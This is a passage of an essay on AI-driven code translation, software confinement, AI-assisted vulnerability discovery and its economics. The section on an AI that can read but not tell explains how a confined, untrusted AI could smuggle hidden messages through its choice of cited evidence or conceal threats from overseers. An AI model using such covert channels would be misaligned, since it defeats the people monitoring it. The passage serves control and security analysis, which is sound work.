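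Most of the regressions came from lines that look the same in Zig and Rust but behave differently. In one, a correctness check also added a file to a list. Zig runs such checks in every version of a program, but the Rust equivalent is left out of the version that users get, so the file was never added. Another regression exposed an old mistake that the translation had copied, in which the program counted one place past the end of an array. The Zig version could have overwritten other memory, but the Rust version stopped.

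Liu (2026) objects that passing tests confirms only known behaviour on known paths, not what happens after an error or under heavy load, and that no person has read all of Bun's new code. According to Jovanović, no person has read all of GitHub's 800,000 lines either. Bun's memory safety is also incomplete. Its AI-generated *Rust codebase audit* (2026) counted 13,365 `unsafe` blocks in May and judged that about 4,000 would have to stay, many because Bun relies on a JavaScript engine written in C++.

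Differential fuzzing goes further than a fixed set of tests by feeding the same partly random inputs to the old and new programs and looking for differences in the results. Google used it when AI helped to rewrite giflib, a library that reads GIF images, though InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that people still had to supervise. A proof that the two programs are equivalent would cover every input, but in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (2025), Alvin Cheung, who works on such a proof for TRACTOR, calls extending his method to C and Rust "a complex and unsolved problem". The theorem must also be stated carefully, because a Rust program that matched the C program exactly would also leak whatever the C program leaked.

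The price of writing the code is no longer the main obstacle. Van Deursen's *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* reproduces a job advert from late 2025 in which a Microsoft engineer set a goal of "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code". After an outcry, the engineer explained that this was a research project and that nobody was rewriting Windows with AI. Five months later, Bun's port translated about 49,000 lines of old code a day, faster than the goal. At Bun's price of 31 cents a line, translating the 31 million lines of the Linux kernel would cost about $10 million in computing. But few old programs have tests as thorough as Bun's, and without them nobody would know whether the translated code worked correctly.

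### Rebuilding without the quirks

All these projects copied the old program's behaviour as closely as they could. Drexler would instead rebuild the whole stack, starting from the processor's defined operations, to avoid what *Breaking Software Bottlenecks* calls the "ugly task" of reproducing every old bug.

Replacing a system can cause trouble because people and other programs come to depend on its quirks. Bun's old code ignored a stray byte at the end of certain text files. The Rust version treated the byte as an error and stopped, so the developers restored the old behaviour. In a hospital, a label printer might work only because the booking program adds two zeros to every patient number. No requirement mentions the zeros, and the person who knew about them may have retired.

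Drexler's plan partly answers this, because quirks matter only where something outside the rebuilt part relies on them. If AI replaces the booking program and the printer's software together, the zeros can be dropped. The more of the stack one project replaces, the fewer quirks it has to keep, but the more it has to switch over at once. *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026) describes how GitHub avoided a single switch by replacing its runtime in 128 separate changes, which meant keeping the old and new parts compatible at every step. Rebuilding from the bottom therefore looks practical for a car or a phone, whose maker controls most of the software, but much harder for a hospital with equipment from 50 suppliers.

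### Limiting what a flaw can reach

Confinement limits the damage from the some flaws that will remain. On an ordinary computer, a program can use nearly everything that belongs to the person who started it. If a nurse opens a malicious letter that exploits a flaw in the document viewer, the attacker can read all the nurse's files and send them out over the network.

In an object-capability system, a component can act only on what it has explicitly received access to. A capability is a reference that both identifies a thing and gives permission to use it, and a program cannot forge one. Opening the letter would then work like this:

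1. The viewer starts with no access to files or the network.
2. The nurse picks the letter in a small, trusted file chooser, which can see all the files.
3. The chooser hands the viewer a capability to read that one letter, and another to draw in one window.
4. The letter exploits the flaw, and the attacker's code now controls the viewer.
5. The code looks for patient records and a network connection, but the viewer holds no capability for either, so it has nothing to ask the operating system for.

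The attacker can still show the nurse a false version of the letter. The protection disappears if someone gives the viewer access to the whole folder for convenience. Confinement helps least with programs that need wide access. A records server has to read every record, so a flaw in its login page exposes them all.

According to *Breaking Software Bottlenecks*, languages, operating systems and cryptographic protocols can all enforce capabilities, and software built on them inherits the guarantee. The verified seL4 kernel, for example, enforces capabilities between programs. Developers divide a system into parts and decide which capabilities each part receives. This can take months for a large program, but the code inside each part may not need to change.

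#### Attacks on verified aircraft

DARPA tried the approach on real vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012. Professional testers first took over an ordinary quadcopter. Researchers then rebuilt its software with verified components and languages that rule out memory errors, and the testers could no longer take it over.

The harder trial used Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly without a pilot. The researchers put seL4 on its mission computer and moved existing software into separate compartments, so they did not have to rewrite all of it. In 2015 the testers started with control of the compartment that held the camera software. They had six weeks and knew far more about the system than a real attacker would. They could disrupt that compartment, but they never broke out of it or interfered with the flight.

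Six weeks without a break-in is weaker evidence than a proof, and the proofs covered only the foundations of the aircraft's software. They also would not stop someone from jamming the radio. But the testers started with access to the aircraft's computer, which an attacker normally has to find a flaw to gain, and the remaining flaws did not let them reach the controls.

#### An AI that can read but not tell

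The same design can limit an AI that nobody fully trusts. Drexler imagines one that searches private records for signs of a threat, such as preparations for an attack. The AI can read every record, but it has no network connection and can only pass specific evidence to a reporting program that people have verified. That program releases the evidence only if it meets the privacy rules. The system can also erase the AI's memory after each search.

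Even if the privacy rules are right, permitted reports can carry hidden messages. If the AI may cite any one of 1,024 records as evidence, its choice can convey ten bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A hundred reports could carry 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, to an accomplice who knew the code. Designers can reduce the leak by limiting the number of reports, though the limit might block a genuine warning. They cannot make the AI report a threat it would rather hide. Drexler says such limits can help control AI but do not replace AI that behaves well.

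### Getting the software into use

A safe version of a program protects only those who install it. Dnsmasq runs in many home routers, and flaws disclosed in 2017 let attackers take over some of them. A Rust version would reach an old router only if the maker still produced updates and the owner installed them. Some devices cannot accept new software. On others, Arvinte and Cornelius note, the Rust compiler or its standard library may not work, and code that controls the hardware needs `unsafe` Rust anyway. They suggest building memory checks into the processor, but existing devices would need new processors to get them.

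Aircraft, trains and medical devices also need approval, and a changed program generally needs fresh evidence that it is safe. Wallach (2026) reports that several suppliers offer Rust tools qualified for use in cars, while those for aircraft, rail and space are still planned. It took 18 years for CompCert, the verified compiler, to count towards the certification of flight software. Proofs might eventually shorten approval, since they are stronger evidence than tests, but regulators must first agree which proofs to accept and who checks the specifications.

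Bradley and Sastry want the US government to favour memory-safe software when it buys. Such a rule would mostly affect new purchases. If a hospital keeps its infusion pumps for 12 years and replaces the same number each year, half of the old pumps will still be in use six years after the rule takes effect.

Many owners also have little reason to pay, because much of the damage falls on others. Suppose a water company could replace its control software for $2 million. An attack has a one per cent chance of happening each year and would cost the company $10 million and the city $500 million. The company's expected loss is $100,000 a year, so it would take 20 years to recover the cost. The city, which does not own the software, has an expected loss of $5 million a year. If cheaper rewriting cut the cost of replacement to $200,000, the company would recover its money in two years. But cheaper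 code would hardly reduce the total cost if most of it is for testing, approval and shutting down the plant.

Open-source libraries have a similar problem, because thousands of companies depend on them and each would prefer that another company pay. Bradley and Sastry's budget therefore includes $10 million in grants to the volunteers who maintain the libraries, and five people to help users switch.

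Confinement is often the only one of the three remedies an owner can apply without the maker's help. A hospital can move its old pumps to a separate network where they can reach only the server that sends them drug limits. An intruder who takes over the receptionist's computer then can't reach the pumps directly, though one who takes over the server still can.

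## Whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI

Replacing or confining old software takes years, and attackers can use AI the whole time. The offence-defence balance is how much attackers gain from a given effort compared with defenders. Suppose a criminal and a hospital each spend $10,000 on AI that looks for flaws in the hospital's booking program. If the criminal usually breaks in before the hospital fixes the flaw, the balance favours offence.

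The balance may favour attackers in the short run and defenders in the long run. At first, most people will still be using old code, and attackers will have new tools for finding its flaws. Attackers may have little left to find once AI has checked, rewritten or formally verified most programs. Drexler's fourth premise holds only if defenders get through the short run without a decisive loss, and a later advantage does not guarantee that they will.

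### Hanson's case for a dangerous transition

The economist Robin Hanson expects the short run to go badly. He was writing some weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding flaws, in April 2026. His argument, in Overcoming Bias' *The Coming Hackastrophe*, has four premises:

1. Most software is full of security holes, because developers hurried to market. It has survived because people needed a lot of work to find and use the holes.
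2. AI does this work far better, and within a year or two it will be widely available.
3. Holes are much easier to find and use than to patch.
4. AI can help firms rewrite their programs securely, but this takes time, partly because AI has few examples of secure software to learn from.

Hanson concludes that for a few years anyone may be able to hack most software cheaply. Firms would then withdraw programs and drop features, leaving the public with much less software.

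The first premise has held up well, even for some of the world's most closely examined code. In November, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described one run of an automated system that confirmed 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, each of which could give a user more control over the computer than they should have. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw, including a proposed patch. The second premise also looks right about ability. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20 per cent of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the start of 2025 and over 85 per cent in 2026.

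The fourth premise is weaker than it was. AI agents translated Bun's half a million lines of code in 11 days, and proof checkers can now supply AI with any number of examples of code proven free of a particular kind of flaw. Rewriting software is still slow, but mainly because the new code has to be tested, approved and installed.

Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. In tests by Mierczuk and colleagues, most AI-written patches for complicated flaws failed, which supports Hanson. But defenders have options besides patching. One of Hanson's readers replied that AI can watch a network's traffic and block an intruder before they do serious damage, even if the flaw is still there. Another reader's firm, however, had begun setting aside offline computers in case every machine on the internet was unusable for months.

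### Schneier's "instant software"

In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) takes a deliberately optimistic view of AI's progress and imagines programs that an AI writes on request for one user, who may delete them after use. A hospital might request a program on Monday to plan one week's shifts, then delete it on Friday. Attackers would have no copy to study, any flaw would last five days, and an exploit would probably work nowhere else. These advantages shrink if the hospital keeps the program for years or uploads it to a shared library where attackers can download it.

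Schneier expects new software to favour defenders, because developers can use AI to remove the easily findable flaws before release. For the old software that fills the world, he thinks the outcome turns on five unknowns:

1. How well AI finds flaws in commercial programs whose source code is secret.
2. How much better AI gets at writing secure code.
3. How quickly AI can produce reliable patches and customers can install them.
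4. How many flaws there are, how hard the subtle ones are to find, and how well attackers coordinate.
5. Whether attackers can manipulate the AI systems that defenders use.

Schneier predicted that AI would soon be able to find flaws in software without the source code, using only a copy of the finished product. Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) supports this. It describes critical flaws that an unreleased model found in browsers and operating systems, including one that lets an attacker disable Windows computers remotely. Microsoft doesn't publish the Windows source code, so secrecy seems to protect commercial software less than it used to.

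The evidence on new code is less favorable to defenders than Schneier's optimistic case. Coding models still write many insecure functions unless someone asks for more secure code, and companies are installing new software quickly. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reports that researchers at Alt Security found dozens of flaws in programs built on the Model Context Protocol, a 2024 standard that lets AI assistants work with other systems. Developers had released fixes for the five flaws that Alt Security had made public, but many of the others were still awaiting fixes. These flaws are also relevant to the fifth unknown, because a company that connects its AI assistants to more of its systems gives more access to any attacker who can hijack or mislead an assistant.

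### What a search leaves behind

Suppose a program has 100 flaws and a defender finds each one with probability 0.95, independently of the others. On average the defender misses five, and the chance of finding all 100 is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. To have an even chance of finding them all, the defender would have to find each flaw with a probability of about 0.993.

The attacker still has to find one of the flaws that the defender missed. If the attacker finds each flaw with probability 0.5, again independently, the chance that the defender misses a given flaw and the attacker finds it is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. The chance of this happening for at least one of the 100 flaws is 1 − 0.975¹⁰⁰, or about 92 per cent, so an attacker with a much weaker tool still usually gets in.

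The assumption of independence matters a great deal. If both sides use the same model, they will probably miss many of the same flaws, and the five that remain may go undetected until a better model appears. The defender then needs to get that model before attackers do.

A proof changes the calculation because it rules out a whole class of flaw, however many the program would have contained. If 70 of the 100 flaws are memory errors and a proof rules out all memory errors, the defender only has to find the other 30. The chance of finding all 30 is 0.95³⁰, or about 21 per cent. Anthropic gives a similar reason for its work on proofs, saying that AI now finds and exploits bugs so easily that the standard defences are no longer sufficient.

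### Bugs that do not crash

Many of the other 30 would be logic bugs, in which a program breaks a rule its developers expected it to follow. For example, a hospital's billing program might refund more than a patient paid. The program doesn't crash, so neither ordinary fuzzing nor a proof that the program can't crash would reveal the mistake.

In December, Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using AI to find logic bugs, and the simplest worked best. In agentic code review, an agent reads the code, guesses where it might break a rule and tests the guess. In an informal correctness proof, the AI argues, without a proof checker, that the code is correct. The other two methods combine AI with an older tool, either fuzzing or symbolic execution. Symbolic execution treats a program's inputs as unknowns and works out which values would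 cause a failure.

*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the results for Claude Mythos 5 on 21 known bugs. The researchers gave the model only the source code in one set of trials, and in the other they also told it which rule the code was supposed to follow.

| Method | Bugs found from code alone | Bugs found when told the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
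| Informal correctness proof | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with AI | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution with AI | 0 | 13, of which the tool confirmed 2 |

Knowing the rule made a large difference in finding bugs, so a good specification is useful even if nobody proves that the program meets it. This should favour defenders, since the people who built a program know best what it is for. However, they have to write the rules down, and attackers can read whatever an open-source project publishes.

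The test was small, and nine of the bugs came from one program, the database SQLite. It was also generous, because the model had three runs at each bug and could submit up to 1,000 inputs in each run. The researchers counted a bug as found if any input gave different results in the repaired and unrepaired versions, so a lucky guess could have been enough.

Newer models did much better at code review without the rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. A developer who had searched with Opus 4.5 and fixed everything it found could still be vulnerable to an attacker using Mythos 5.2. The researchers also found new bugs in macOS, in the Rust compiler and in the part of Linux that checks whether small add-on programs are safe to run inside the kernel. A bug in either of the last two could undermine protections that many other programs rely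 on.

### Reports are outrunning repairs

Finding flaws helps defenders only if someone repairs them. Suppose researchers disclose 40 flaws a month to a group of developers, who take about a month and a half to patch each one. About 60 flaws (40 × 1.5) are then open at any time. If AI doubles the reports to 80 a month and patching takes as long as before, about 120 are open, and developers would have to patch each one in half the time to get back to 60. If they can patch only 40 a month, the backlog grows by 40 every month.

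Reporting a flaw does not by itself make a program weaker, because the flaw was already there. The danger depends on how many people know about it. Reports can leak, and an attacker with a similar model could find the same flaw.

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April, has produced the largest public record of this problem. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview so that they could repair important software before similar models spread. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these organisations found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in the first month. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects.

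*Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes the company's figures for disclosed and patched flaws in those projects on 22 May. The main November figures come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), and the higher patch count comes from its *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

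| Stage | November 2026 | 22 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the AI reported | 37,966 | 23,019 |
| Flaws that people reviewed | 6,376 | 1,752 (apparently serious ones only) |
| Flaws that reviewers confirmed as real | 6,009 | 1,587 |
| Flaws disclosed to the projects | 5,087 | 1,596 |
| Flaws patched | 217 or 629 | 97 |

Between the two dates, the number of disclosed vulnerabilities rose by about 3,500 and the number patched rose by at most 532, so there was at most one confirmed patch for every six or seven new disclosures. The number awaiting a patch roughly tripled. More than four-fifths of what the AI had reported still awaited human review.

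The count of patches is unreliable. The lower figure comes from Anthropic's ledger of individual flaws. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) noticed a similar mismatch in September, when the company's dashboard listed 421 patches and its ledger listed 202. Both figures may be too low, because some projects fix flaws without announcing the fixes. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier called the data "fishy" in May and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust without releasing details.

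The flaws are also less serious than Claude's ratings indicate. Where Garrity could compare ratings, Claude had rated 91.5 per cent of the flaws high or critical, while the projects' maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 per cent. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) describes reports that Anthropic began sending to some projects without a person checking them first. Of 34 published reports to curl, a widely used program for transferring data, the maintainers rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and had yet to assess nine.

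OpenAI's counterpart, Daybreak, put people between the AI and the maintainers from the start. OpenAI says that more than 30 open-source projects joined its Patch the Planet initiative, and that the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to handling them. Engineers at the security firm Trail of Bits check every flaw before reporting it, because the models raise many false alarms, and then write patches in the way each project prefers. Each of the 948 Linux flaws that OpenAI found also came with a patch, and the company says that the kernel's maintainers are moving quickly. A flaw remains open until maintainers accept the patch and owners install it.

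Companies repair their own code faster than volunteers can. In three weeks, customers used one of Anthropic's commercial tools to patch more than 2,100 flaws, while some open-source maintainers were asking the company to slow down. But even a large staff is not always enough to keep up. ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026) describes dozens of Microsoft engineers and managers meeting in mid-May as the company raced to fix the flaws Mythos Preview had found.

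#### How long patches take and what attackers do

In May, Anthropic said that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch. The true average is probably longer, because maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, and the two-week figure leaves out slower repairs that were still unfinished.

Researchers have traditionally kept a flaw secret for 90 days so that the software's developers can repair it. In November, Anthropic decided to shorten this period, from January 2027, to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for others, with exceptions for software that is hard to update. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that the 90-day period was based on the assumption that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw, but independent rediscovery is increasingly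 common. This reasoning is sound if the shorter deadline makes maintainers faster, but if they are already working as fast as they can, more flaws will be published without a patch.

So far attackers have made little recorded use of the flaws that Anthropic reported. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, counted 442 entries in the public list that credit Anthropic and found signs that attackers had exploited only two. Reassuringly, disclosure has not given attackers many usable flaws. But the count is little evidence about the flaws that attackers find with their own AI, since they don't report those. Matthews mentions that outages and cyberattacks disrupted the United States and other countries in the autumn, but these would support Hanson's forecast only if attackers had used AI to find or exploit the flaws involved.

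### The PHP emergency

The most serious public case so far came on 21 October, when the developers of PHP released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Under the right conditions, the flaws could let someone without an account run code on a web server, according to *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (The PHP Foundation, 2026). *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) puts the share of websites affected at 70 per cent.

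Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that one flaw was known before the AI review, and that its history goes back to a security audit in 2024. The developers knew of no way to use it to take over a server, and every repair they considered had drawbacks, such as breaking older programs or requiring changes to many add-ons. The few people who understood that part of PHP were busy, and work on a repair stopped and restarted for months. Then in August, a review by AI companies showed how urgent the problem was.

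Defenders did better over the next two months. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* says that the security firm Calif found a critical flaw using GPT-5.6 Sol, and that another firm, Wiz, independently found that flaw and a second one. PHP's maintainers led the repair, and companies including Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, prepared protections before the announcement. Those protections could help sites whose owners had not yet installed the patch.

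Constantin reports OpenAI's view that AI found the flaws before attackers did. If so, the margin was small. EconoTimes' *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted exploit on 17 October, four days before the patch, though Amazon couldn't tell whether it would have worked on real systems. If two friendly firms could find the same flaw within months of each other, an unfriendly firm could find it too.

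The public also briefly had less software, as Hanson predicts. Greig reports that companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline. EconoTimes' *PHP Patches Two Critical Flaws Found Through AI-Assisted Research* (2026) adds that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, shut down supporting services until it could patch them safely. Because owners had a patch to install, the disruption was much shorter than the years of reduced service that Hanson describes. Owners of unmaintained software with a similar flaw would face a harder choice, since they might have no patch to install.

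### Why Firefox could keep up

The best result for defenders came from the web browser Firefox. In 2025 its maker, Mozilla, fixed about 20 to 30 security bugs a month. In April 2026 it fixed 423, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Claude Mythos Preview had found 271 of these for one version, Firefox 150, and Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 high severity. Earlier in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 security flaws in the browser, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026).

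Mozilla built a system that searched many files at once, tried to reproduce each suspected bug with a test and discarded any it couldn't. It also removed duplicates and passed the rest to the engineers responsible for the code. More than 100 people contributed code, and many worked long days. AI did most of the bug-finding, but Mozilla could keep up because it had enough skilled people to write and review the fixes, and a way to send them to users quickly.

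Some of Mozilla's earlier work also stopped attacks by the AI. Security researchers had previously broken out of the browser's confined processes by altering certain shared objects, and Mozilla had responded by making those objects unchangeable by default instead of patching each case. Engineers who read the records of the AI's search saw it try this route many times and fail. The change had blocked a whole class of attack, much as a proof does, though without a proof's certainty. The AI did find other ways out of confined processes, so containment needs checking as well.

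Hanson's third premise is therefore false for Firefox, at least when Mozilla learns of the flaws first. It looks true for a software library maintained by one volunteer, and even more so for an infusion pump whose manufacturer has closed. Whether the same AI helps attackers or defenders more depends on whether someone can repair the software.

#### Whether defenders can find every flaw

The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, who calls the defects "finite" and thinks defenders can "finally find them all". If he is right, that would settle Schneier's fourth unknown in the defenders' favour. Mozilla's engineers do not think they have found all of Firefox's bugs yet, and new code can add more. They plan to have AI check each change as it arrives to reduce the number of new bugs.

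The overlap between two independent searches gives a rough estimate of how many flaws remain. Suppose the first search finds 80 flaws, the second finds 75, and 60 appear in both. The second search found 60 of the 80 flaws that the first found, or three-quarters, so it probably found about three-quarters of all flaws, which puts the total near 100. Together the searches found 80 + 75 − 60 = 95 different flaws, so about five remain.

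Rediscovery makes flaws harder to keep secret, but it is also a sign of progress in finding them. VulnCheck reports that duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. However, estimating the total number of flaws from the overlap between two searches gives too low a figure when both find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones. The results on logic bugs suggest that this happens often, because each new model found bugs that its predecessors had missed.

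### How long the head start lasts and who shares it

Restricting a powerful model gives defenders time only until attackers have a similar one. Open-weight models limit that time because anyone can download them and run them on their own machines, where no company can monitor their use or cut off an attacker. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity.

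If that lag applied to Mythos Preview, which was announced in April, an open-weight equivalent would have arrived six to seven months later, between early October and early November. By then maintainers had patched only a small fraction of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Defenders' head start may have been even shorter, because attackers can also misuse other companies' closed models. Anthropic warned in May that several companies would soon have equally capable models, and Schneier denied that Mythos was better than its rivals at finding flaws.

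Even seven months is short compared with the time a repair takes to reach users. Suppose reviewers need a month to check a flaw, its developers need 90 days to patch it, and a hospital needs six months to test and install the patch. The whole process takes about ten months, or eight if the developers finish in 30 days. To be protected by the end of the seventh month, the hospital would also have to test and install the patch within five months.

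Each new closed model gives defenders another head start, but only on flaws that older models couldn't find. If developers use each model to fix most of the remaining flaws, later attackers will find fewer and fewer. If the backlog of unfixed flaws keeps growing instead, each new open-weight model will let attackers find flaws that defenders have known about for months.

Restricted access also leaves most defenders out. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that Glasswing later expanded to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Starting with the makers of widely used software makes sense, because one repair to a browser protects everyone who installs it. But most hospitals, water companies, small device makers and governments have no access, and many of them run programs that no Glasswing partner is responsible for.

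Free scanning for open-source projects helps some of the people left out, if they apply and have time to deal with the results. It doesn't help a hospital with an old infusion pump that runs closed-source software. Once a capable open-weight model appears, the hospital could use it to examine the software, but attackers would get the model on the same day. Since the hospital can't repair the software anyway, restricting the pump's network access would protect patients more than a list of flaws would.

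## What cheap software does to firms, markets and jobs

The economic half of Drexler's fifth premise is that plentiful software changes economic structure. This depends mainly on how much a program costs to write and how many people share that cost.

### How many buyers a program needs

Let F be the fixed cost of writing a program, n the number of users, and c the cost of serving one user, including hosting and support. The average cost per user is F/n + c. F has usually been so large that software firms have looked for programs that many customers will accept, even if no customer finds the fit perfect.

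Suppose a firm spends $500,000 to write a program that schedules kidney dialysis, and charges each clinic $10,000 for it. The firm needs 50 buyers to recover the development cost. If AI cuts that cost to $25,000, the firm needs only three. If the firm also spends $2,000 supporting each clinic, each sale contributes $8,000 towards the development cost, and the firm needs 63 buyers instead of 50, or four instead of three with AI.

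Programs with many users gain much less, because their share of the fixed cost was already small:

| Buyers | Average cost if F is $500,000 | Average cost if F is $25,000 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $168,667 | $10,333 | 94% |
| 50 | $12,000 | $2,500 | 79% |
| 1,000 | $2,500 | $2,025 | 19% |
| 100,000 | $2,005 | $2,000 | 0.2% |

Cheap code should lead to many new programs for small groups, such as clinics that treat one rare disease, but should have little effect on the cost of spreadsheet software.

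The fixed cost also includes things that AI may not make cheaper. If the dialysis program needs $200,000 of trials and official approval, its total fixed cost falls from $700,000 to $225,000. At $10,000 a copy, and leaving out support, the firm then needs 23 buyers to cover that cost, down from 70. It would need only three if the program didn't require trials or approval.

### Building instead of buying

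In 1987 Brooks advised firms to buy ready-made programs where they could, because splitting the development cost among even a few users greatly reduces what each one pays. This advice gets weaker as the development cost falls. When 50 clinics share a $500,000 program, each saves $490,000 compared with writing its own. If the program costs $25,000, each saves $24,500, and a clinic might give that up for a program that matches its own routines.

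Maintenance costs often determine whether it is cheaper to build software or buy it. If a supplier charges a clinic $10,000 a year, the clinic pays $50,000 over five years. Building its own program for $25,000 and maintaining it for $4,000 a year would cost $45,000 over the same period. If maintenance costs $6,000 a year instead, the total rises to $55,000, and buying is cheaper. Maintenance includes security patches and on-call support, including on weekends.

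The supplier can also cut its price, since it still spreads its costs over many customers. So the option for clinics to build their own software limits what suppliers can charge even if no clinic does so, and suppliers' profit margins could shrink before they lose customers.

A large code base should protect its owner from rivals less than it used to. Agents translated Bun's half a million lines of code for $165,000, though they had the source code and thorough tests, which a rival would usually lack. Suppliers also keep customers by storing the customers' records in a format that other programs can't read, but that barrier is falling too. Cockroach Labs' agents took less than two days to extend its migration tool to read a competitor's database.

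### Dispersion or concentration

Some people expect cheap software to spread production across more firms and users. Small firms can enter more markets, and users can make their own tools. A head nurse could ask an agent for a tool that lists the patients to discuss at shift change, and have it altered the next week, without waiting for a supplier to decide that enough hospitals want the feature. Schneier's "instant software" is an extreme version of this.

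Free software, which anyone may use, change and pass on, could also gain. In *The Software Cost Transition* (2024), John Balis argues that AI could help volunteers catch up with better-funded companies even if it speeds up both equally, because each kind of program has a limited number of useful features. Suppose a word processor can have 1,000 of them, and a company adds 200 a year while volunteers add 20. The company finishes in five years and the volunteers in 50. If AI makes both ten times as fast, the volunteers finish in five years, and after that the company has no extra features to sell. Balis thinks Git, a free program that tracks changes to code, has already reached this point, and that a rival with $10 billion to spend might still fail to displace it.

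The argument's weak point is its assumption of a fixed ceiling, because users keep asking for changes, as Brooks noted. A word processor, for example, now has uses for AI that nobody listed ten years ago. Balis also exempts several kinds of software, including video games, banks' own apps, programs tied to patented hardware, and programs that depend on a service users cannot run themselves, such as very powerful AI. If most programs come to depend on such AI, the last exemption could cover much of the market.

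Others therefore expect markets to become more concentrated. When one ingredient of a product becomes cheap, buyers choose between products based on what is still scarce. If anyone can write a dialysis program for $25,000, clinics may prefer the supplier with data from a million past treatments, an existing contract with the hospital, or insurance that covers the program's errors. Computing power and the best AI models are also scarce, and a few companies own most of both. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* lists economic concentration among the questions Drexler says little about.

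Several measurements could help to tell these predictions apart:

| Measurement | Dispersion | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| New programs | Many, with plenty of users | Many, but established ones keep most of the users |
| Prices | Fall for most software | Fall for code, but hold up for AI, data and trusted products |
| Revenue | Spreads to small firms, or disappears as customers build their own | Moves to AI suppliers and the largest software firms |
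| AI models | Cheap open-weight models do most of the work | Customers go on paying for the best closed models |

### More programs, but few more users

The number of new programs has risen. The research firm Sensor Tower estimates that the number of new apps in Apple's App Store fell by 48 per cent between 2016 and 2024, then rose by 30 per cent in 2025 (Tilley, 2026). In the first half of 2026 the number doubled from a year earlier to about 560,000, according to *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%* (Sellers, 2026).

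The App Store had a boom before coding agents existed. Appfigures' *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year* (2025), which uses a different count, gives more than a million new apps for 2016, 474,000 for 2018 and 557,000 for 2025. The 2025 recovery was modest by past standards, but the pace in 2026 is much closer to the old peak and may have passed it.

*App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026* (Mendes, 2026) reports that downloads rose by only 2 per cent while releases doubled. If new apps' share of downloads stayed the same, the average new app had about half as many downloads as one released a year earlier (1.02/2 = 0.51).

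Programmers are also sharing more code. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) found that after coding agents arrived in February 2025, growth in new packages of reusable code rose to 23 per cent on Python's main registry and 123 per cent on Rust's. New public projects increased by 67 per cent over the previous twelve months, and GitHub now holds more than a million files named AGENTS.md, which contain instructions for coding agents. According to the study, spam, changes in the registries' rules or an influx of new developers may explain part of the growth, and its counts don't measure how much usable software people gained.

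Money has gone mainly to AI apps. Worldwide spending inside apps rose 4.4 per cent to $45 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while downloads rose only 0.1 per cent, according to Sensor Tower figures reported in *AI應用顛覆App市場生態* (吳, 2026). Revenue from generative AI apps rose 103 per cent, ChatGPT overtook TikTok as the highest-earning app, and Claude climbed to eighth. Spending per download rose about 4 per cent, so these figures show no sign of a general fall in prices, although expensive AI subscriptions could be hiding a fall elsewhere.

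Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) puts the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at an annual rate of $100 billion by July. By comparison, analysts forecast revenue of $11.5 billion for one quarter at Salesforce, a leading supplier of business software, or about $46 billion a year, according to MarketWatch's *Salesforce earnings will give a status check* (2026). The AI companies' revenue overstates what they earn from cheap software, because it includes chatbot subscriptions as well as coding and much of it is spent on computing.

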